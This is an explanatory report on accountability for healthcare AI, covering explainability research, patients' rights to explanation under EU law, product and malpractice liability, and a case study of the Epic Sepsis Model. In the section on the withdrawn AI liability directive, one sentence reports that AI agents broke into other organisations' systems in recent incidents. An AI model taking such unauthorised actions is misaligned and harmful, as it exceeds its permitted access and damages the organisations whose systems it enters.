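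Two other styles of explanation did better in several studies. One shows the clinician similar past cases, and the other names medical concepts, such as an irregular edge. But Ud Din and colleagues call the research methodologically fragile, and rejected 90 papers at the final stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs in written patient cases. The AI's advice changed their choices, but adding explanations in the form of feature attributions did not change them further. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had influenced their doses.

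Some results are more favourable. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, though it also links highly reassuring explanations to over-reliance. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, explanations appeared to lower users' confidence when software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces was wrong, but the margins of error were large. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the correctness of the AI and clinicians' prior attitudes had more consistent effects than explainability. A hospital with a limited budget would therefore probably protect patients better by finding the model's errors than by buying a version that displays heat maps.

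### Validation or explanation?

Two papers from 2021 made the general case against relying on explanations. In one, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguished models simple enough for people to follow from opaque models with an explanation added afterwards. The added explanation comes from a second calculation that only approximates the opaque model, so it can make clinicians feel they understand the model when they don't. They wanted regulators to focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials where appropriate.

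Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual patient. If a heat map highlights the right part of the lung, the clinician tends to assume that the model based its output on the same findings she would have used, but the map does not establish that. The three recommended rigorous validation on varied groups of patients instead.

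Supporters of explanations reply that developers can use them to find faults. If heat maps for hundreds of X-rays keep highlighting chest drains, the model is probably relying on a shortcut that its average accuracy would hide. Ghassemi and colleagues largely accept this, because finding a pattern across many images does not depend on trusting any single map. The dispute is therefore mainly about using explanations for individual patients.

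Another reply is that people cannot contest an output without knowing what produced it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes this argument and its rebuttals. A model can be accurate for 95% of patients and still raise a false alarm because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples. No validation study would reveal that mistake, but an attribution showing that lactate contributed most to the alarm might prompt a nurse to repeat the test. This works only when the clinician has information about the input that the model lacks. In Jabbour's experiment, the model's own rule was faulty, and clinicians had little to compare it with.

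Patients also want reasons, which an error rate does not give them. Explanations can persuade them. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested how well people without medical training understood radiology reports. Among readings where people were likely to start with the wrong idea and the AI was correct, 88.9% of final answers were right with explanations and 76.4% without. It is less certain whether patients can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Afolabi and colleagues showed five doctors and ten laypeople chatbots' answers to real health questions. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated them all about equally.

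Validation is the better basis for approving a model, while explanations are useful for investigating one. Because they are poor substitutes for each other, the FDA's exemption for software whose advice clinicians can review has a weakness. If the explanation shown is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model produced its recommendation, a clinician can review it without checking the model itself.

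### What a patient can demand

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because that phrase appears only in its non-binding preamble. Where Article 22 allows solely automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* said it was unclear what this information should consist of.

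The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this question in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check, and the firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret. The information it did provide suggested that she had very good credit.

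The court held that Article 15 gives people in this position a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to give the woman a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

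The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must match how the system worked. A hospital might therefore fall short if it gave a patient a chatbot's written reasoning without checking for that match.

Most patients will not have this right, however, because it applies only to automated decisions. Article 22 does not cover a case where a radiologist reads the X-ray herself, unless she relies so heavily on the software that it effectively makes the decision. It is more likely to cover software that clears X-rays alone. Automated decisions based on health data also need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Quebec's health information law has a similar gap. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, it entitles patients to the reasons and main factors behind a decision only if the decision was exclusively automated.

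Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that people make with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out.

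Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Most AI medical devices are instead high-risk through the product laws in Annex I (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). Article 86 therefore does not cover them, and the patient with the missed tumour could not use it.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists emergency triage tools under Annex III if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that does assess patients may be a medical device, and if it needs a notified body, the draft guidelines classify it under the device route. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation if the triage tool makes no clinical assessment, but not if it assesses her symptoms.

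| Situation | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads an X-ray with AI marks | Usually not | No |
| Software clears an X-ray alone | Probably | No |
| Tool ranks emergency patients without clinical assessment | Only if staff effectively let it decide | Yes, if the effect is significant |
| Public authority uses AI to assess eligibility for care | Only if staff effectively let it decide | Yes, if the effect is significant |
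| Insurer uses AI only to check a health claim | Only if staff effectively let it decide | Generally not |

Both rights are also hard to use. The patient would normally have to ask the hospital, which can explain only what the developer has told it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that Article 13 of the AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, but sets no specific level of explainability. Enforcement can take years. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the woman was still trying to enforce that decision when the EU court ruled in February 2025.

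### Which forum can use which explanation?

A professional board judges the clinician's own reasons for agreeing with the software, and the AI's explanation is at most evidence about one of those reasons. An explanation she saw at the time can help the board even if it misdescribed how the AI reached its output, because it shows what she was told.

| Explanation | What it can establish | Who can use it |
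|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which areas affected the score, if the method is reliable | Auditors and notified bodies, across many images |
| Feature attribution | How much each input moved the prediction, relative to a chosen comparison | Auditors and notified bodies; a hospital committee, when an input may be wrong |
| Counterfactual | Whether a particular change would have altered the output | Data protection authorities and courts; a hospital committee |
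| Written reasoning | What the clinician read, but not why the model gave its answer | A professional board, as evidence of what she relied on |

Explanations therefore serve the product level at least as well as the decision level, where Bagave and colleagues put them. A hospital committee or board can use them only if the hospital saves what appeared on the screen. A language model may write different reasons the next time someone asks, and the developer may replace the X-ray software before the patient complains.

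In the missed-tumour case, the most useful explanation would come from testing the software afterwards, not from anything the radiologist saw. The developer could digitally add the same nodule to other parts of the X-ray and rerun the original version of the software. If the software marked the nodule everywhere except behind the heart, the device regulator would have good reason to ask how many other tumours it had missed there.

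## Who pays when a patient is harmed?

A device regulator that learned of such a weakness could order the software off the market, but would not compensate the patient. She normally has to make a legal claim to recover her lost earnings and the cost of extra treatment. She could sue the developer for a defective product, the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software carelessly, and the radiologist or the radiologist's employer for the misread X-ray. These claims correspond roughly to the product, process and decision levels.

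Health Education England, which trained NHS staff, noted in 2023 that clinical AI had too little case law to show how courts would apply these rules. This is still largely true, so lawyers have to reason from older cases.

### One injury, three claims

Suppose staff took the patient's X-ray with a portable machine, a type the developer had never tested the AI on, and the tumour spread during the year before anyone found it.

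| Claim | What she must prove | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice (decision level) | A competent radiologist would have reported the tumour, and earlier treatment would have helped | The X-ray; the opinions of other radiologists | Hospital, which must normally give her a copy of the X-ray |
| Hospital negligence (process level) | A careful hospital would have tested the software on portable X-rays, and this would have led to earlier treatment that helped | Test results, hazard log, committee minutes, staffing records | Hospital |
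| Product liability (product level), under EU law | The software was less safe than the public has a right to expect, and this caused her harm | Test data, design records, error reports, the version of the model in use that day | Mostly the developer |

Quinn's *Adapting to the Future* sets out the British rules on malpractice. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if other doctors disagree. Since the 1997 Bolitho case, a court can reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis. The patient therefore needs a radiologist to testify that no responsible colleague would have called this X-ray clear. She can at least get the image and show it to an expert, although an expert who knows there is a tumour will find it more easily than the original radiologist could have.

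Quinn also discusses Wilsher, a 1988 case in which a doctor could meet the duty of care by asking a more senior colleague for help, and asks whether consulting an AI might count too. The comparison is weak because software, unlike a senior colleague, has no duty of care to the patient that would let her sue over its mistakes.

Proving a mistake is often easier than proving that it made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from about 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, but in England the patient must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have produced a better outcome.

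If the claim succeeds, the radiologist is unlikely to pay the damages herself. In England, the NHS trust that employs her is liable for her negligence and pays through a state-run scheme. In the US, an insurer usually pays. The person accountable for a decision is therefore often not the one who pays the damages.

Vicarious liability makes a hospital pay for an employee's mistake without proof that the hospital itself did anything wrong. Quinn considers extending this to AI, so that a hospital would be liable for its software much as it is for its staff. A court would then need a standard for judging the software, and Quinn mentions one proposal, the "reasonable computer".

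A claim that the hospital itself was negligent takes more steps to prove. The patient must show that a careful hospital would have tested the software on portable X-rays, that the test would have revealed the problem, and that the hospital's response would have led to an earlier diagnosis. The hospital holds nearly all the evidence. The blank column in the hazard log would help her greatly if she knew the log existed. American hospitals can also keep some records out of court, because a 2005 federal law protects many reports they prepare for patient safety organisations. Congress wanted staff to report errors frankly, but the protection can prevent a patient from finding out what the hospital learned from another patient's case.

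### Software under the new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024; Directive 2024/2853), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes developers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

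A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. If nobody could reasonably expect software to find more than 95 of every 100 nodules, missing the other five may not be a defect. The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the software failed on a recognisable group of images, such as those from portable machines. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must also consider whether it failed to do so. The patient's lawyer could argue that this applies to nodule-finding software too.

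Warnings do not necessarily protect the developer, because according to the preamble, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the developer to disclose the blind spot behind the heart, but a developer that did so could still be liable for it. A clear restriction on use might, however, affect what people can reasonably expect of the product. Releasing a better version later does not by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

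The directive also affects several actors whose position is less obvious:

- **The data supplier.** Information is not a product, so the hospital that supplied the archive is probably not liable under the directive for its faulty labels. If those labels made the software unsafe, the developer pays.
- **A company whose model runs inside another company's product.** If a defective language model makes a medical product unsafe, the patient can claim against both companies. Free open-source software from outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its faults.
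- **A hospital that builds its own model.** The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The preamble adds that products made for publicly funded services can be covered, and gives medical devices as an example of products that may go into use without a sale. A hospital could therefore be strictly liable for an in-house nodule finder that no notified body had ever examined.

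Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination alone. If an algorithm like Optum's passed over a European patient for extra care, she would have to show that missing that care damaged her health to be compensated.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient usually cannot find out how a model works before she sues. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to compile or explain the evidence in a form that she and the judge can understand, rather than just provide a file of model weights.

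This duty applies to the parties in the case. If she sues only the developer, her access to the hospital's logs depends on national law, and without them she may not be able to show which version of the software processed her X-ray.

She still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the court must presume some of these in certain circumstances.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the X-ray software |
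|---|---|---|
| The developer does not disclose evidence as required | Defect | It withholds its results for portable machines |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | It lacks logging that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | Defect | It crashes and shows another patient's result |
| She has established a defect that typically causes this kind of harm | Causal link | It misses tumours on portable X-rays, and hers spread untreated |
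| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever she has shown to be likely | Nobody can explain why the model failed on her image |

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The one for excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The European Parliament and Council list machine learning and innovative medical devices as factors that can make a case too complex, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works to qualify. The presumption about safety rules will become more useful once the AI Act's logging duty applies to medical devices in 2028.

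None of this shows whether a year's delay changed the course of the cancer. A judge could presume that the defect caused the harm, but the developer could then call an oncologist who thinks the patient would have died anyway.

### Updates after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control. The developer remains liable if an update in March made the X-ray software worse, or if the software became dangerous because the developer failed to supply a necessary safety update. If the developer supplied the update but the hospital never installed it, the developer can argue that the failure was outside its control, and the patient may have to claim against the hospital for negligence.

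Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Its value for AI is uncertain, because a developer could have discovered many faults by testing the system on more kinds of X-ray. States can limit the defence, and Finland, which has long excluded it, is continuing to do so.

The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. She also cannot sue more than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

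### Where the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so the directive won't cover most of the imaging software now in hospitals at first. A substantial modification, unlike a small fix, can bring an older product under the directive, because the law treats the modified version as a new product.

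Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, to apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament still had no government bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four states therefore had laws ready, and others may have finished in the autumn.

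The delays matter because a patient generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If her state is late in implementing it, the court would have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. National laws may differ even once they are finished. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

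### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive leaves negligence claims to national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion directive for these claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the deployer of a high-risk system, as well as its developer, to disclose evidence. If a patient had shown that the hospital ignored the instructions or fed the software unsuitable images, such as the portable X-rays, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the software's wrong output.

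The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. A patient can now get help proving a claim against the developer, but EU law provides no equivalent help against the hospital. The withdrawal therefore left the largest gap at the process level.

In October 2026, the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

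Opinion does not divide entirely by party. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, listed the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law when interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The issue had revived after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in recent incidents, so a new law might focus on those agents and do little for patients. Kokalari's answer does not help patients either, because the AI Act allows fines and product withdrawals but gives an injured person no right to compensation.

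### Why American claims against developers are hard

In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to physical objects. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped judges decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed. A patient's chances of winning a product liability claim over healthcare AI therefore depend partly on where she lives.

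In many states, she must also describe a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm. An engineer can point to a safer fuel tank for a car, but her expert might have to train another neural network and show that it finds her tumour without producing too many false alarms elsewhere. A developer can also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, under a rule that courts developed for prescription drugs and medical devices.

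FDA review can block a patient's claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, bars state-law claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA had compared it with an older device without imposing specific requirements on its design. Nearly all AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so most developers cannot use the *Riegel* defense.

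Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched 803 American court cases and found 51 in which software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury. Most of these did not involve modern AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a surgeon ordered continuous monitoring of a patient's oxygen, but the ordering software scheduled a check for the next morning, and the patient suffered brain damage. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the software's design was negligent. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a court upheld a verdict against the maker of a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart during surgery because of a software fault.

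In these two cases, lawyers could point to a particular default setting or malfunction. The patient whose tumour was missed has only an unmarked image as evidence, and a model that misses some tumours may be working as designed.

Contracts can then move the cost to the hospital. Mello and Guha warn that a licence may limit the developer's liability or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses from lawsuits. Under the second kind of clause, the patient can still sue the developer, but if she wins, the hospital may have to reimburse the developer. Large hospitals can negotiate, but small ones may have to accept the standard terms. When the hospital bears the cost, the developer has less financial reason to fix a weakness that only it can fix. The European directive forbids contracts that limit what the patient can claim, but it does not generally stop a developer and a hospital from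 agreeing who bears the final cost.

### How jurors might judge a clinician

American malpractice cases can go to a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

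Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected AI advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, gained no similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI. That is reassuring for AI companies, but a doctor who correctly thinks standard treatment is wrong for her patient may see a legal risk in departing from it once an AI has recommended it.

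Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a case much closer to the missed tumour. They told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| The AI's result | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
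|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how rarely it does so | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was clearly worse off than one without an AI, but a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake was not clearly better off. Information about error rates helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but the smaller changes in the cancer case could be due to chance.

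The cardiologist in Jordan who saw danger in both following and overriding an AI was therefore partly right, at least about American opinion. In the case of the missed tumour, the software's failure to flag it would probably do little to protect the radiologist. Her lawyer would have good reason to tell the jury how often the software is wrong.

Participants in both studies read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which facts count against a clinician than about how many jurors would find against her.

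### Joint accountability and joint and several liability

Bagave and colleagues want clinicians and the AI team to share accountability for decisions. The legal rule of joint and several liability sounds similar, but it concerns only money. It lets an injured person collect the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. That party can then try to recover a share from the others.

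Suppose a court awards the patient €500,000 and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%, but the developer has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole €500,000 from the hospital, which bears the loss. If each party is liable only for its own share, as in some American states, she receives €200,000. In either case, no one has to explain to her what went wrong. A joint inquiry would require the hospital and developer to explain, but it would not require them to compensate her.

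The Product Liability Directive requires joint and several liability among the companies liable for a defective product. Whether this liability also extends to a negligent hospital or radiologist depends on national law. But if defective software caused the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which cannot reduce it by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed the tumour. This helps protect clinicians from becoming "liability sinks", at least where the patient can prove a defect.

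### Who should pay?

Reformers have proposed several ways to spare patients the work of finding the right defendant.

| Reform | Who pays | What the patient must prove | What incentive remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-wide liability | The hospital or its insurer, for everyone and everything involved in its care | Negligent care or a defective tool caused the harm, without having to identify whose fault it was | Strong for the hospital; for the developer, only if the hospital can recover money from it |
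| No-fault fund | Taxpayers, or hospitals and developers through a levy | Treatment caused the injury or, in some schemes, better care would have avoided it | Weak, unless the levy depends on safety records |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | The developer's insurer | The same as now, unless the law also changes | Moderate, if safer products get lower premiums |

Hospital-wide liability would change little for patients of English NHS hospitals, where the trust already pays for harm caused by its staff, except that it would also cover faults in the software. It would change more in the US, where many doctors are not hospital employees. The hospital is a sensible place to start because it chose the software, set the radiologist's workload and holds the logs. But it cannot retrain a commercial model, and unless the law also stops developers from passing their losses back by contract, the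 hospital could end up paying for faults it could neither see nor fix.

Several countries have established no-fault schemes. New Zealand has compensated people for accidents without requiring proof of negligence since 1974, and people covered by the scheme generally cannot sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays for some missed diagnoses if an experienced specialist would have interpreted the findings correctly. The patient does not have to show that anyone was to blame, but might get nothing for a tumour so faint that most specialists would have missed it.

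A levy could finance such a fund for AI. If a country's hospitals used AI on a million X-rays a year and 50 patients qualified for an average of €200,000 each, the fund would need €10 million a year, or €10 per X-ray, before administrative costs. A flat levy would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Charging more for software with a worse record would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but only if hospitals detected and reported the errors.

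The Product Liability Directive allows states to set up funds, preferably financed from outside the public budget, for people who get no compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Such a fund would supplement lawsuits rather than replace them, so it would preserve more of the developer's incentive than New Zealand's approach does.

Compulsory insurance would help patients get compensation when a developer is bankrupt, but they would still have to prove their claim. The MDR already requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. Insurers could also demand evidence of testing before they cover a product, much as a notified body does. At first, they would have few past claims to base premiums on, so they might charge every AI company the same or refuse to cover AI at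 all.

Patients would probably be best served if the hospital paid first and then recovered the developer's share, with the same rights to evidence and the same presumptions that the directive gives patients. A hospital is better able than a sick person to pursue a software company. Small hospitals would need pooled insurance to cover the payments until they recovered that share. If the fund or hospital paid without a trial, someone would still have to investigate. In New Zealand, a Health and Disability Commissioner can investigate a patient's complaint whether or not the patient has received any money.

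## What do the three levels show in a real case?

Unlike the missed tumour, which is an invented case, the Epic Sepsis Model is a real system that researchers have tested often enough to show what went wrong at each level. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it as early as possible.

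### How the model spread

Epic Systems supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals. It released the sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model is a formula that weights items in a patient's record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

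Epic built the formula on data from three healthcare organisations and let each hospital choose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

Epic also gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using the sepsis model.

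### The Michigan test

In June 2021, Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. An AUC doesn't count correct alerts, though Tech Brew (2021) took 0.63 to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time. The researchers counted correct alerts separately, using Michigan's alert score of 6.

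| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model set off an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

### Why most alerts were false

Just 12% of the alerts were right. That share depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, here 33%. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that set off no alert, here 83%. Prevalence is the share of all stays that involve sepsis, here 6.6%. For every 1,000 stays:

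1. Sepsis occurs in 66, and 33% of these set off an alert, which makes 22 correct alerts.
2. The other 934 do not involve sepsis, but 17% of them set off an alert anyway, which makes 159 false ones.
3. The hospital therefore gets 181 alerts, of which 22, or 12%, are right.

Most of the model's alerts were wrong, mainly because sepsis is rare. Stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by 14 to 1, so if 17% of them trigger an alert, the false alerts outnumber the sepsis cases. Even if the model had caught every case at the same specificity, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct. A hospital could not have calculated that percentage from Epic's AUC, which does not depend on how common sepsis is.

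### Product: a model that predicted treatment

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if a hospital billed for it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

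The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribed them because she suspected sepsis could raise her patient's score, and the model would then be credited with predicting sepsis that she already suspected.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture order, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In this last test, 5% of alerts were right. Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, staff would have learned almost nothing from an alert. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall.

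The mistake resembles the one in Optum's algorithm, which predicted cost when hospitals needed to know about illness. In both cases, the developer's accuracy figures could be correct for what the model predicted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another team, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model.

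Epic should have had to defend its definition to someone before hospitals relied on the model. But it supplied the first version without FDA review, and its customers had to judge the product largely from the information Epic gave them. Outsiders had less information. Dutta and colleagues write that, even for the current version, full details of its development are available to Epic's customers.

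### Process: who should have tested it?

Epic disputed the Michigan results. It told Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model's performance. Epic also objected that the alert score was too low for doctors and nurses, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

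The objection about the score is weak, because a score of 6 was within the range Epic suggested and Michigan used it for its real alerts. The objection about calibration is stronger, but it also counts against Epic. If the model needed tuning at each hospital before anyone could rely on it, a hospital could learn little from Epic's accuracy figures about how the model would perform there on the first day.

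Some hospitals tuned the model and reported benefits for patients, but Becker's Hospital Review notes that this took at least a year. Many hospitals never tested it, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. Epic's payments also gave hospitals a reason to start using the model sooner.

One test at the start would not have been enough either. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how alerts surged when the pandemic began, and hospitals had to handle them while staff were already under strain.

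The hospitals should have been accountable for not testing the model, but no outside body required them to test it. A hospital's own committee could demand a test, if the hospital had such a committee and its members thought to demand one.

### Decision: eight patients to find one

At Michigan's alert score, staff who checked each patient on the first alert would have assessed eight people to find one with sepsis. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, the system produced so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

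A doctor who ignores alerts that are wrong seven times in eight is behaving reasonably on average, but she will sometimes ignore a correct one. If that patient dies, a medical board can ask her why she dismissed the alert, but it cannot ask Epic how it defined sepsis or the hospital's committee why it chose a score of 6. Those answers would explain why she had stopped trusting the alerts.

No alert came in time for the other 1,709 patients with sepsis. The Michigan researchers did not study whether the lack of an alert reassured staff, as an unmarked mammogram seems to reassure radiologists.

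There is some evidence that the alerts helped. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the first model came into use. But the study identified sepsis patients through billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases. That would have lowered the death rate even if no more patients survived.

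### How the failure moved between levels

| Level | What went wrong | Who should have answered | Forum in 2021 | What the forum could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The model predicted treatment more than illness | Epic | None before sale | Nothing until hospitals were already using the model |
| Process | Hospitals switched it on without testing it | Hospitals | Internal committees, where they existed | Change the alert score or stop using the model |
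| Decision | Staff stopped responding to alerts | Clinicians | Medical boards | Judge one clinician's care of one patient |

A court could have questioned all three, but only if an injured patient had sued and could link her injury to the model.

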